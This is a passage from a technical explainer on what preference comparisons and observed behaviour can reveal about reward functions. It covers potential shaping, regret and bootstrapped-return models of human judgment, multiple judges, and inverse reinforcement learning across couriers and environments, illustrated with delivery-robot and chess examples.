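The place of value usually doesn't matter for picking the best plan. Potential shaping changes the return of every plan from the same start by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the return shifts equally for every possible outcome, and so does the average. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. An application tolerates ambiguity if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result. Finding the best plan in the same environment tolerates most of the ambiguity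 in the table above.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping is harmless. A robot that learns by trial and error keeps estimates of how good each situation is. If it receives the shaped reward, it updates them exactly as a robot with the original reward would if that robot had started with the potentials as its estimates. In the example, the second robot would start by guessing that the bridge is worth 5 points, and experience would correct this.

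According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), potential shaping is the only kind of added reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged for every reward and every environment. Researchers therefore generally remove the effects of shaping before measuring how far apart two reward functions are, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes.

For some purposes, though, it matters which steps get the value. A designer who wants to interrupt a delivery at the first bad step can't rely on the learned step rewards to find it. A robot that plans only ten minutes ahead might head for the bridge because its plan ends there with a total of 5 points. The constant matters when the owner is deciding whether a delivery is worth making at all. A function that ranks all the routes correctly in one city may also fail in another, as a later section explains.

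The main exception to this tolerance concerns error-free choices when outcomes are random. Suppose a trip through the zone takes 20 minutes and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian, while the detour takes 26 minutes and is perfectly safe. Each minute costs 1 point, a trip with an injury costs x points in total, and the user has no other objection to the zone. The robot should take the zone if

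0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × x < 26, so if x < 6,020.

No route in this city takes more than an hour, and the user ranks every plan with an injury below every plan without one. This shows only that x is more than 60. If x is 1,000, the robot should take the zone, and if it is 10,000, it should take the detour, but the ranking of complete plans is the same in both cases. The user could determine x by comparing an injury with detours of several days, but this environment has no detours that long.

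Showing the user actual trips makes this worse, because the trip through the zone will look better 999 times out of 1,000, whatever x is. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives an example with random outcomes where comparing single trips can favour the worse way of behaving. It would be better to ask whether the user would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury to save six minutes. The method in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead plans for the worst reward function that still fits the evidence. Here x has no upper limit, so a robot using this method would always take the detour.

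This exception is important for someone who wants to separate ends from means. People often choose the safe road to avoid results that rarely happen, and a ranking of finished trips may never show how much those results matter to them.

### Chains of comparisons and several judges

A learner doesn't need every possible comparison to get this far. If B leads A by 2 and C leads B by 1, then C leads A by 3. Suppose each plan is a dot and each compared pair is joined by a line. If the lines connect all the dots, the learner can work out the lead between any two plans by adding the leads along a path between them. A thousand plans form 499,500 pairs, but 999 pairs are enough if they connect all the plans and the user judges each pair often enough to reveal the size of the lead. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the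 same kind of path for users who say directly how much better one plan is than another.

Missing comparisons can leave more than one constant undetermined. If the user only compares routes that start from the same depot, north or south, the learner can add 10 points to every southern route without changing any prediction about those comparisons. A potential of −10 at the south depot adds exactly those 10 points. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that whenever two sets of plans differ in how often they begin in each state, some potential reverses the preference between them.

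Language models have this problem on a large scale, because raters usually compare two answers to the same request, not answers to different requests. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only the order of answers to each request can always find the best model, since those rankings don't show whether fixing the answer to one request matters more than improving the answer to another.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend the idea of connected comparisons to several judges. Each judge k has a trust value αₖ, and the model multiplies every lead by it:

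P(judge k prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₖ(G(B) − G(A))).

A judge with a high αₖ is reliable, one with αₖ = 0 guesses, and one with a negative αₖ tends to pick the worse plan. The choices depend only on the product of trust and lead, so high trust with a small lead can produce the same choices as low trust with a large lead. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the judges can be compared if the comparisons connect all the plans and shared pairs connect all the judges who don't merely guess. A shared pair is one that two judges have both assessed and whose plans differ in value. If one judge's choices on such a pair imply a product of 2 and another's imply 6, the second judge has three times the trust value.

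The returns are then known up to a constant and a factor, but the factor may be negative. Reversing every lead and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether most judges are reliable and crossings are bad, or most are perverse and crossings are good. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable judges outnumber perverse ones and starting the learner without favoring any plan, so that the majority sets the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable judges and one perverse one, this always gave the right sign, compared with 36% of runs that started from large random scores. With one reliable judge and three perverse ones, it always gave the wrong sign.

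In those simulations each judge assessed separate pairs, so the theorem did not apply. The judges were linked only because the learner fitted a single reward function to all of them, which Hosseini and colleagues say does not guarantee identifiability. The theorem concerns the returns of complete plans, so even when it applies and the sign is right, a reward of 10 points at the door remains indistinguishable from 5 at the bridge and 5 at the door.

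### When the user can't say which is better

So far, every answer has been a choice or a tie. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also lets the user answer that two plans are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Learning algorithms commonly discard such answers, even though these contain information about where the objectives conflict.

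In this model, each plan has a separate value for each objective. A clear preference becomes more likely as the sum of the differences between the plans grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more. Suppose route B is 6 points better than route A on safety and 4 points worse on speed. The differences, +6 and −4, have a sum of 2 and a gap of 10. Ordinary choices, without an "incomparable" option, would reveal only the sum. If the learner can find out both the sum and the gap, it can infer that B is 6 points better on one objective and 4 points worse on the other, but not which objective is which.

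Comparisons of complete plans can leave the two objectives ambiguous because the learner doesn't know how large a conflict has to be before the user calls two plans incomparable. A user who does so readily might see safety and speed differences of 6 and −4 between two plans, while a more decisive user might see 11 and −9. Both pairs add up to 2, but the numbers are 10 apart in the first and 20 apart in the second, and the two users could give the same answers. If the learner assumes the wrong sensitivity, each objective it learns is a blend of the real ones. For example, it could learn a safety difference of 11 when the real differences are 6 and −4, because 11 is one and a half times the safety difference minus half the speed difference. Drago and colleagues prove that the total value is always identifiable if the comparisons are varied enough and each objective is a weighted sum of known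 features.

With three or more objectives, the sum and the spread no longer determine the separate differences, even up to their order, and infinitely many sets of objectives fit every answer equally well. The designer also has to know how many objectives there are, and the model doesn't require one of them to concern the result and another the manner. For example, someone could want both speed and safety for the sake of the parcel.

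## Do people judge a plan by what happened, how well it was chosen or where it leads?

Comparing segments can show that the bridge is worth nothing in itself only if people count the points inside each segment and ignore what comes after it. Suppose the robot earns all 10 points at the door, and a user compares a segment in which it drives onto the bridge with one in which it waits at the kerb. Neither segment contains any points, but most users would probably pick the bridge because it brings the robot closer to the door. A learner built on the assumption that people add up the points in each segment will then assign the bridge a value of its own.

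What we can learn from a comparison therefore depends on what people count when they make it. Researchers have proposed three main answers, and each gives a segment a score that replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Three scores for the same segment

A segment starts in state s₀, ends in state sₙ and collects the rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁ on the way. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment:

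R = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Knox and colleagues propose regret instead. Let V*(s) be the highest total the robot can still earn from state s onwards. If every action has a certain result, then

regret = V*(s₀) − (R + V*(sₙ)).

The first term is the best total the robot could have reached from the start of the segment, and the bracket is the best total it can still reach after the segment. Regret is zero if every step was among the best available, and positive otherwise. Under the model, people tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

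Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return,

R + V(sₙ),

where V(s) is the user's own estimate of the points still to come, which may be wrong.

For example, a robot might be 10 minutes from the door and lose a point per minute. In one segment it drives towards the door for two minutes, and in the other it drives away for two minutes. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model predicts that the user will choose each segment equally often. The regrets are 0 and 4, and the bootstrapped returns are −10 and −14 if the user estimates the rest of the trip correctly. The regret and bootstrapped-return models therefore both predict that the user will choose the segment towards the door 98% of the time.

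Partial return can also favour the wrong segment, as Knox and colleagues illustrate with a car near a brick wall. In one segment, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. If a scrape costs 5 points and a crash 100, the scores are:

| Score | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape | Preferred segment |
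|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −5 | Speeding towards the wall |
| Regret | 100 | 0 | Escaping |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 | Escaping |

Regret and bootstrapped return can rank two segments differently when the segments start in different places. A robot that is 3 minutes from the door and drives the wrong way for a minute has a bootstrapped return of −5 and a regret of 2. A robot that is 20 minutes away and drives the right way for a minute has a bootstrapped return of −20 and a regret of 0. Someone who judges by prospects prefers the first segment, and someone who judges by the quality of the decisions prefers the second.

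### The captured queen

A chess player who wants only to win will usually prefer segments in which they capture the opponent's queen. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and everything else is worth 0, and the player expects to win 90% of the time after the capture and 50% of the time without it. A segment with the capture and one without it both have a partial return of 0. A learner that assumes the player judges segments by partial return can explain the player's choices only by giving points for the capture itself, treating it as a goal rather than a way to win. A program trained on that reward may capture a queen when it could checkmate.

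Marklund and Van Roy, who use this example, see signs of the same thing in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the learned rewards reflected points not yet scored. With bootstrapped return, the learner can keep the reward for the capture at 0 and attribute the difference to the player's estimates, 0.9 and 0.5.

But a reward of 0.4 for the capture and an estimate of 0.5 afterwards would add up to the same 0.9. If both segments begin in the same position, we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the player's choices. We can instead compare a segment that includes the capture with one that begins just after it, with both ending in the same position. The estimate for that position then cancels, and a player who judges by bootstrapped return will prefer the first segment only if they value capturing the queen in itself. This is the fixed-result test again, with the final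 position as the result.

### Wrong beliefs about the way to the treasure

Regret also looks ahead, so it can explain why the player likes to capture the queen. However, a learner that assumes users judge by regret must also assume that they know the best way to act. Marklund and Van Roy show what happens when users don't know this, using the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One segment takes a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other takes two steps towards the treasure. Some users may think that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

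Suppose the treasure is six steps to the right of the robot and worth 10 points, and the robot loses 1 point per step. The left edge is actually seven steps from the treasure, but someone who believes in the wrap-around thinks it is only two steps away.

| What the user believes | Bootstrapped return, left | Bootstrapped return, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge is a dead end | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 | Right |
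| The grid wraps around | −1 + 8 = 7 | −2 + 6 = 4 | Left |

Both users want the same thing. If the edge really is a dead end, the second user's choice wastes a step. A learner that assumes regret and is given the grid's layout will then infer that something on the left is valuable. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can instead infer that the user expects to reach the treasure that way.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the choices allow this separation whenever the user's preferences satisfy two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the user's preferences between whole futures, including gambles over futures, so that, roughly, the user prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward.

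Under the second axiom, the user imagines how things will continue after each segment, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine beginning with it. These expectations can be entirely wrong, but they have to follow the same rules in every comparison, and the segment's effect on the imagined future has to fade in the long run.

So some reward function r and some estimate V reproduce all the user's preferences between segments through bootstrapped returns. In any such pair, r alone ranks whole futures as the user does, and the learner doesn't need to know what the user believes.

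In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two artificial users both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but only one knew that the robot could not pass through walls. The learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments, a lot for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of the rewards. Learning was slower when the users' estimates of the future varied more, and faster when all the segments ended on the same square. Real users might not choose between segments the way the artificial ones did.

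The theorem also assumes that the states record everything the user cares about. A user might dislike crossings only because they could crack a vase inside the parcel. If the states don't record cracks, a route with a crossing and a route without one can end in the same state. The learner will then count the user's dislike as part of the goal, although it comes from a belief about what crossings do. Marklund and Van Roy mention the reliance on observed states as a limitation. They also note that a real user might change their beliefs about the environment while watching a segment, which the model leaves out.

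Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions for a learner that does not know how people judge. The table shows whether unlimited choices lead it to a reward function that matches the user's goals, if the learner itself knows how the environment works:

| The user judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
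| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret | If the user's beliefs are right | If the user's beliefs are right | If the user's beliefs are right |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Partial return is a bootstrapped return with every V set to 0, which explains the top right entry. The middle row shows that none of these learners can correct the mistaken beliefs of a user who judges by regret.

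### Costs that equal-length segments cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues ask which model would let a learner infer more if people followed it exactly. They prove that choices based on regret determine the set of best ways to behave, if the user compares all segments of a given length often enough. The segments with zero regret rank highest, and they contain exactly the best actions in each state. The proof covers both users who make mistakes and users who never do. But it doesn't guarantee that the learner can recover the full set of feature weights, since different weights can make the same route best.

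They prove that when people judge by partial return, even error-free choices may not determine which behaviour is best. In one of their examples, adapted here to a delivery robot, the robot can take a one-step shortcut that loses 10 points or a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step loses 4 points (8 in total) and worse if each loses 6 (12 in total). A user who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the shortcut in both cases. The same problem arises with any other fixed segment length if the detour is long enough. Comparing the two complete routes once would solve it.

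Noisy choices do not help to identify a constant penalty per minute when both segments last equally long, as the two-second segments do, because adding the same number of points to every minute changes both totals equally. If the learned reward is 2 points per minute too high, a penalty of 1 point per minute becomes a bonus of 1, and the robot may drive around for ever instead of delivering the parcel.

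Choices between complete plans of different lengths can show whether a constant has been added to the score for each minute. With the true penalties of 1 point per minute and 4 per crossing, route C (19 minutes, one crossing) scores −23 and route D (24 minutes, no crossings) scores −24, so the user usually picks C. Adding 2 points per minute would change the scores to 15 and 24, and the user would almost always pick D.

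Knox and colleagues ran into this problem. In their first round of data from people, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. With this data, the learner that assumed partial return did worse than a robot moving at random, while the one that assumed regret did nearly as well as possible. They collected a second round that included pairs in which one segment ended sooner than the other, mainly to help the partial-return learner.

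### Fifty people and a delivery van

Those data came from a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and both end the trip. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people. They excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

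Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the typical probability assigned to the choice the person made was 56% under regret, 54% under partial return and 50% under guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, but both might do better on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had picked many pairs on which the two models disagreed.

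The most informative result on what people count when they judge a plan comes from a model with three free weights, one each for the value of the start, the points collected and the value of the end. Its loss was 0.55.

| Model | Start | Points collected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct estimates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to the 50 people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

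These people gave the future almost as much weight as the points they could see. They also took the start into account, but only about half as much as they would if they judged purely by regret, which puts them midway between judging by prospects and judging by decisions. The result concerns how people use points that someone else taught them, so it may not carry over to what they want for themselves.

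Marklund and Van Roy point out that adding a term for the start would extend their model to people who judge by regret. But the learner would then be unable to determine where value lies, even from segments with different starts. Potential shaping adds Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to a segment's partial return, and adjustable terms for the start and end can cancel both parts.

Assuming regret also led to better learned behaviour when data were scarce. With between 18 and about 90 of the human preferences, the learner that assumed regret came close to the best possible score more often than the one that assumed partial return. With 180 or more, both always came close. In separate simulations on 100 random maps, each learner received 30 choices generated by the preference model it assumed. The regret learner came close to the best score on 83 maps, and the partial-return learner on 73.

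### Where the three models agree

For complete plans, the choice between these models often doesn't matter. Two routes from the same depot have the same V*(s₀), and once the robot has delivered the parcel there is nothing left to earn, so V*(sₙ) = 0. The regret of a plan is then V*(s₀) minus its return G, and

regret(A) − regret(B) = G(B) − G(A).

Route A returns −28 and route B returns −26. If no route is better than B, their regrets are 2 and 0, and the partial return and regret models both predict that the user picks B 88% of the time. Bootstrapped return gives the same prediction if the user also expects no more rewards after delivery. Knox and colleagues state that regret and partial return agree when the routes have the same start, no rewards follow their end, and each action has a certain result.

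This is a real advantage of complete plans for separating ends from means. A chess player who compares two finished games will prefer a win without capturing the queen to a loss after capturing it. The player no longer has to guess what the capture will lead to, so the learner cannot mistake a hopeful guess for a liking. (If the player only ever sees games in which the winner captured the queen, the comparisons are still confounded.)

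The user must also think of the plan as complete. If the robot still has to drive back to the depot, a user may prefer a route that ends at the back door because the return trip is shorter. A learner that treats the delivery as the end of the plan would then infer that the user prefers back doors.

### A winning lottery ticket

Complete plans lose this advantage when luck matters. For uncertain results, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum over all steps of

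V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ),

where Q*(s, a) is the highest total the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. This depends on the odds at the time of the decision and not on the result. A lottery ticket that costs $2 and has a one in a million chance of winning $1 million loses $1 on average:

| Complete plan | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket and win | 999,998 | 1 |
| Buy a ticket and lose | −2 | 1 |
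| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges a plan by what happened prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, while someone who judges by regret prefers no ticket, even knowing that this one won. Bootstrapped return also ranks the winning ticket higher, because it counts the prize and there is no later reward to add.

A learner can find out more about risks from a user who judges decisions than from one who judges results. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. Taking the gamble is right if the prize is 11 and wrong if it is 9. An error-free user who judges by results gives the same ranking in both cases, as with the rare injury in the pedestrian zone. A user who judges by regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11 and the safe option if it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

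The trouble is that a learner usually doesn't know which kind of user it has, and the two kinds can give the same answers for different reasons. Consider two users who see a 20-minute trip through the pedestrian zone on which nobody got hurt, and a 26-minute detour:

- The first judges by results and dislikes crossings as such, at 5 points each. The trip has two crossings, so it costs this user 30 points against 26 for the detour.
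- The second judges by regret and minds only injuries. A trip through the zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, and a trip with an injury costs 10,000 points in total. The expected cost of choosing the zone is 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 29.98 points, again against 26.

Both users pick the detour 98% of the time, the first because they care how the parcel is delivered and the second because they care about a possible result. We can't tell the two users apart by seeing the parcel arrive safely.

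### Teaching people what to count

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either results or decisions, and that training or the wording of the question influences which they use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with similar delivery games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). They wanted to change how people use a given set of points when they compare, without changing the points.

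In one experiment, they displayed the partial return or the regret of each segment next to it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two scores, gave them practice with feedback, and asked them to use it. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a space game with different points. The mildest intervention changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows how often the intended model, applied without noise, predicted people's choices:

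| Intervention | People in each group | Intended model | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39 to 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the score | 42 to 43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then change the game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
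| Train people, then change the game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training works, at least within the same game. Displaying the score is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that the learner is supposed to find. The groups in the other experiments were small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded more than half of the participants in the experiment with the reworded question, mostly for failing checks on understanding and attention.

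Without any intervention, regret predicted around 70% of choices in the last three experiments. But in those games the result of every action was certain and both segments started in the same place, so regret and correctly estimated bootstrapped return rank the segments identically. The figures therefore show that people look ahead, but not whether they judge a segment by its decisions or its prospects.

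Another follow-up could have separated the two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that carried the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Among ten people who simply said which path they preferred, regret predicted 65.9% of choices. A model that counts the points collected and the actual change in prospects, luck included, predicted 67.8%, which is too small a difference to favour either. Asking about decision-making did not move people towards regret here either, as regret then predicted 61.2% of choices.

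People who learned to use partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those who learned to use regret rated theirs at 6.3. Learning partial return made people's answers easier for the learning algorithm to interpret, but perhaps less like their own opinions. Those answers did not lead to better learned rewards in the main training experiment, apparently because too few segments ended early to reveal the penalty for a move. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the results.

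Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since answers based on results can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and answers based on regret can show that buying a ticket is a mistake. This could also help tell apart the two users who avoid the pedestrian zone. If asked which trip turned out better, the user who minds only injuries should pick the faster trip through the zone, while the user who dislikes crossings should still pick the detour. This would work only if both users answered the question as asked. In the experiment where results were certain, asking about outcomes raised the match with partial return by only about ten percentage points.

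## Does what was learned hold when the environment changes?

In the delivery games, researchers chose which segments people saw. Often a learner can't ask people questions and has only a record of what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour. It treats the plan someone carried out as the winner of a comparison with every other plan available at the time.

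What we can learn by watching someone choose depends on the alternatives. Suppose a human courier who never makes mistakes can take any of the earlier routes A, M and B, with two, one and no crossings, and always takes M. As before, this puts the value of avoiding a crossing between 2 and 4 minutes. Asking the courier to choose between A and B would narrow that range, but watching more trips wouldn't, because the courier has no reason to take either route while M is open.

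A reward function that gives 0 points for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every plan equally good. Skalse and colleagues rule it out by assuming that people take each of the best actions at least some of the time.

### Driving because flying is impossible

*Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2009) describes a poor graduate student who would rather fly but usually drives. A learner that counts trips will predict the student's behaviour well until the student gets a better-paid job and can afford to fly.

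To fix this, they compare each trip only with the alternatives available at the time. Suppose a traveller could choose between a plane and a train on 4 days, and took the plane on 3 of them. On 60 other days, the traveller could choose between the train and a bicycle, and took the train 50 times.

| | Days chosen | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 3 | 150 |
| Train | 51 | 50 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 10 |

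Counting days puts the plane last. The method of Li and colleagues keeps the two kinds of day apart at first, then multiplies the weights from the first kind by 50, so that the train has the same weight in both, and merges them. The plane ends up with 15 times the weight of the bicycle, although the traveller never had to choose between the two. Adding up the leads under the Bradley-Terry model gives the same answer. If two sets of plans have no plan in common, the method does not compare them. Finally, the learner uses these weights to fit a set of rules for building plans out of steps, so that it can also judge plans it has not seen.

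Li and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose least-liked plans were the ones most often possible. The learner gained a point for ranking a pair of plans as the user would, lost a point for the opposite ranking, and got nothing for declining to answer. It averaged 0.85 points with rescaling and 0.34 without on a logistics task, and 0.71 and 0.61 on a gold-mining game. With randomly generated users, the learner without rescaling, which only counted, did slightly worse than guessing.

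The method requires a list of the plans that were possible on each occasion, and in these tests a program supplied that list. It also assumes that the odds between plane and train would stay at 3 to 1 if a bicycle were available too. Sen's party guest, who changes seats when an armchair is added, violates that assumption.

In real life, it is often hard to know which plans a person could have chosen. A student who can't afford to fly and a student who is afraid of flying both drive. Watching their usual trips would not tell them apart, but offering each a free plane ticket would.

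### A courier on two river banks

Theorists studying what unlimited observation could reveal usually assume that people behave noisily, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The log odds of choosing one action over another, ln(P/(1 − P)), then equal the difference between the two actions' values. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

Suppose a courier decides every ten minutes whether to spend the next ten on the north or the south bank of a river. From either bank, the courier chooses the south 88% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 2. Let p be the points for choosing the south bank and q the points for each period that begins there. Choosing the south earns p at once and q one period later, after which the courier has the same options as before. The log odds are therefore p + γq. If the discount factor γ is 0.5 per period, the behaviour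 shows that

p + 0.5q = 2.

This fits a courier who gets 2 points for heading south and none for being there, but it also fits one who gets 4 points for being there and none for heading south. No amount of watching would show us which is right.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given person's behaviour under this model. Let π(a|s) be how often the person takes action a in state s, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

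r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a can lead to)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and no other reward functions do. So one number per state stays open, as with potential shaping. With two banks and two actions there are four rewards to find. The behaviour settles two of them, and two numbers stay open. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is the division between p and q.

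If all plans start from the same place and rewards depend only on the state and the action, endlessly watching someone whose actions are noisy leaves the same ambiguity about the rewards as seeing unlimited noisy choices between complete plans. This is because the noise makes the person try everything eventually, but real couriers may never try most of the routes on the map.

### Adding a second courier or a second environment

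Cao and colleagues also prove that two people with the same reward function can be enough to recover it up to a constant, if they have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. Suppose a second courier wants the same things but is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and chooses the south bank 97% of the time. The log odds are now 3.6, so

p + 0.5q = 2

p + 0.9q = 3.6

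Subtracting gives 0.4q = 1.6, so q = 4 and p = 0. The couriers like being on the south bank and don't care about heading there.

A change in the environment can also separate the two preferences. Suppose the police start clearing the south bank at random, so that a courier who chooses it has a 50% chance of spending the next period in the north. The first courier's log odds become p + 0.25q. A courier who likes heading south will still choose the south bank 88% of the time, but one who likes being there will now choose it only 73% of the time.

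*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate whether two couriers are "sufficiently different". Each courier's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, so with n states two couriers leave 2n. Both couriers' numbers must produce the same reward for every action in every state, which gives one linear equation per action in each state. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 2n − 1, leaving only one number free. With two banks there are four equations, and the rank must be 3. The patient and impatient couriers meet this condition, but two equally patient couriers in the same environment give a rank of only 2, so p and q remain mixed.

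Meeting the condition may not help much in practice. If the second courier's discount factor were 0.51, 88.5% of choices should go to the south bank. Recording 89.5% by mistake would raise the estimate of q from 4 to 14.

The calculation also requires the discount factors, which nobody can observe directly. If an analyst wrongly believes that the patient courier's factor is 0.7, the equations give q = 8 and p = −2, which would mean that the couriers strongly like the south bank but dislike choosing it. These values fit both couriers perfectly. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that with wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits or only one does (up to a constant), and that one may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two people, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit,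 so adding a third courier might reveal the analyst's mistake. But all the couriers would still have to want the same things, which seems a strong assumption about people.

Rolland and colleagues prove that in any environment with a feature that changes by itself, such as the weather, some rewards stay hidden however many people we watch. A courier may hate rain but can't affect the weather, so a penalty for every rainy hour changes none of the courier's choices.

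Such a gap is harmless for planning, so Rolland and colleagues also ask when every reward function that fits the people observed would give the right behaviour in a new environment. This happens exactly when watching someone in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. They simulated a robot on a grid where wind pushed it off course. The reward was never fully recoverable, but watching four experts under different wind conditions was enough to plan for any other mix of wind directions.

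Restricting the reward to a few known features can also help recover it. In a model of a company's investments, random changes in productivity made the reward impossible to recover in general, but Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known features.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for weighted sums of this kind, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of plans observed, so four times as many plans halve the typical error. They measure the error by how much it matters for behaviour, much as Zhu and colleagues measured errors by their effect on the pairs shown. Changing p and q while keeping p + 0.5q at 2 would therefore count as no error. The result guarantees a good imitation of the courier in the old environment, but not a correct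 division of weight between heading south and being there.

### Making assumptions instead

Often there is only one environment to observe. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) compares how two fields choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behavior. Econometricians fix the reward of one action in every state. A classic study of bus maintenance, for example, included the cost of replacing an engine in the model, so it did not have to be estimated. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state.

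For the impatient courier, these assumptions give different values of p and q. If choosing the north bank is worth 0 points from either side, then q = 0 and p = 2. If only the courier's location matters, then p = 0 and q = 4. Both pairs of values predict the courier's present behaviour perfectly, but they give different predictions for what happens when the police start clearing the south bank. Kang calls the econometricians' assumption a normalisation and not a restriction. It can fit any behaviour of this kind, but it can still lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes.

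Kang also examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward for states and a potential side by side, in the hope that the reward alone will carry over to new environments. The hope is justified if four conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a certain result.
- The possible moves connect the states in the right way, and the data cover them.
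- Training reaches its exact optimum.

If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns.

### The lane that no longer leads to the bridge

With potential shaping, the delivery robot could gain 5 points for driving onto a bridge and lose them when it drives off, which leaves the total for every complete route unchanged. Whether this stays harmless in a new environment depends on how the program stores the points.

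Suppose the left lane at a fork leads to the bridge and the right lane to the pedestrian zone. The program can attach the 5 points to the move from the fork to the bridge or to the action of taking the left lane. This choice makes no difference as long as the left lane leads to the bridge. Then the city reroutes the left lane to the pedestrian zone. If the points are attached to the move, the robot no longer gets them, and it correctly treats the two lanes as equally good apart from the time they take. If they are attached to the action, the robot still gets 5 points for taking the left lane, and it never loses them again because it never drives off the bridge. If it loses 1 point per minute of driving, it will take the left lane even when that is four minutes slower. If the left lane led back to the fork instead, the robot could drive in circles collecting points.

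The econometricians' answer for the courier has the same flaw. If the 2 points were for arriving on the south bank rather than for choosing it, the courier would get them only half the time once the police started clearing the bank. The log odds would then be 1, and the prediction would be 73%, which is correct.

Points attached to moves can still distort the scores of routes if the discount factor changes. If it falls from 1 to 0.9 per step, the 5 points lost after the bridge count for only 4.5, so every route over the bridge scores half a point too high.

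| What the data leave open | Effect on the best plan after a change |
|---|---|
| Potentials attached to moves | None, if the discount factor stays the same and plans end in the same places |
| Potentials attached to actions | Possible wherever an action leads somewhere new |
| Points on roads that no plan could use | Possible as soon as the roads open |
| One positive scale for all points | None |

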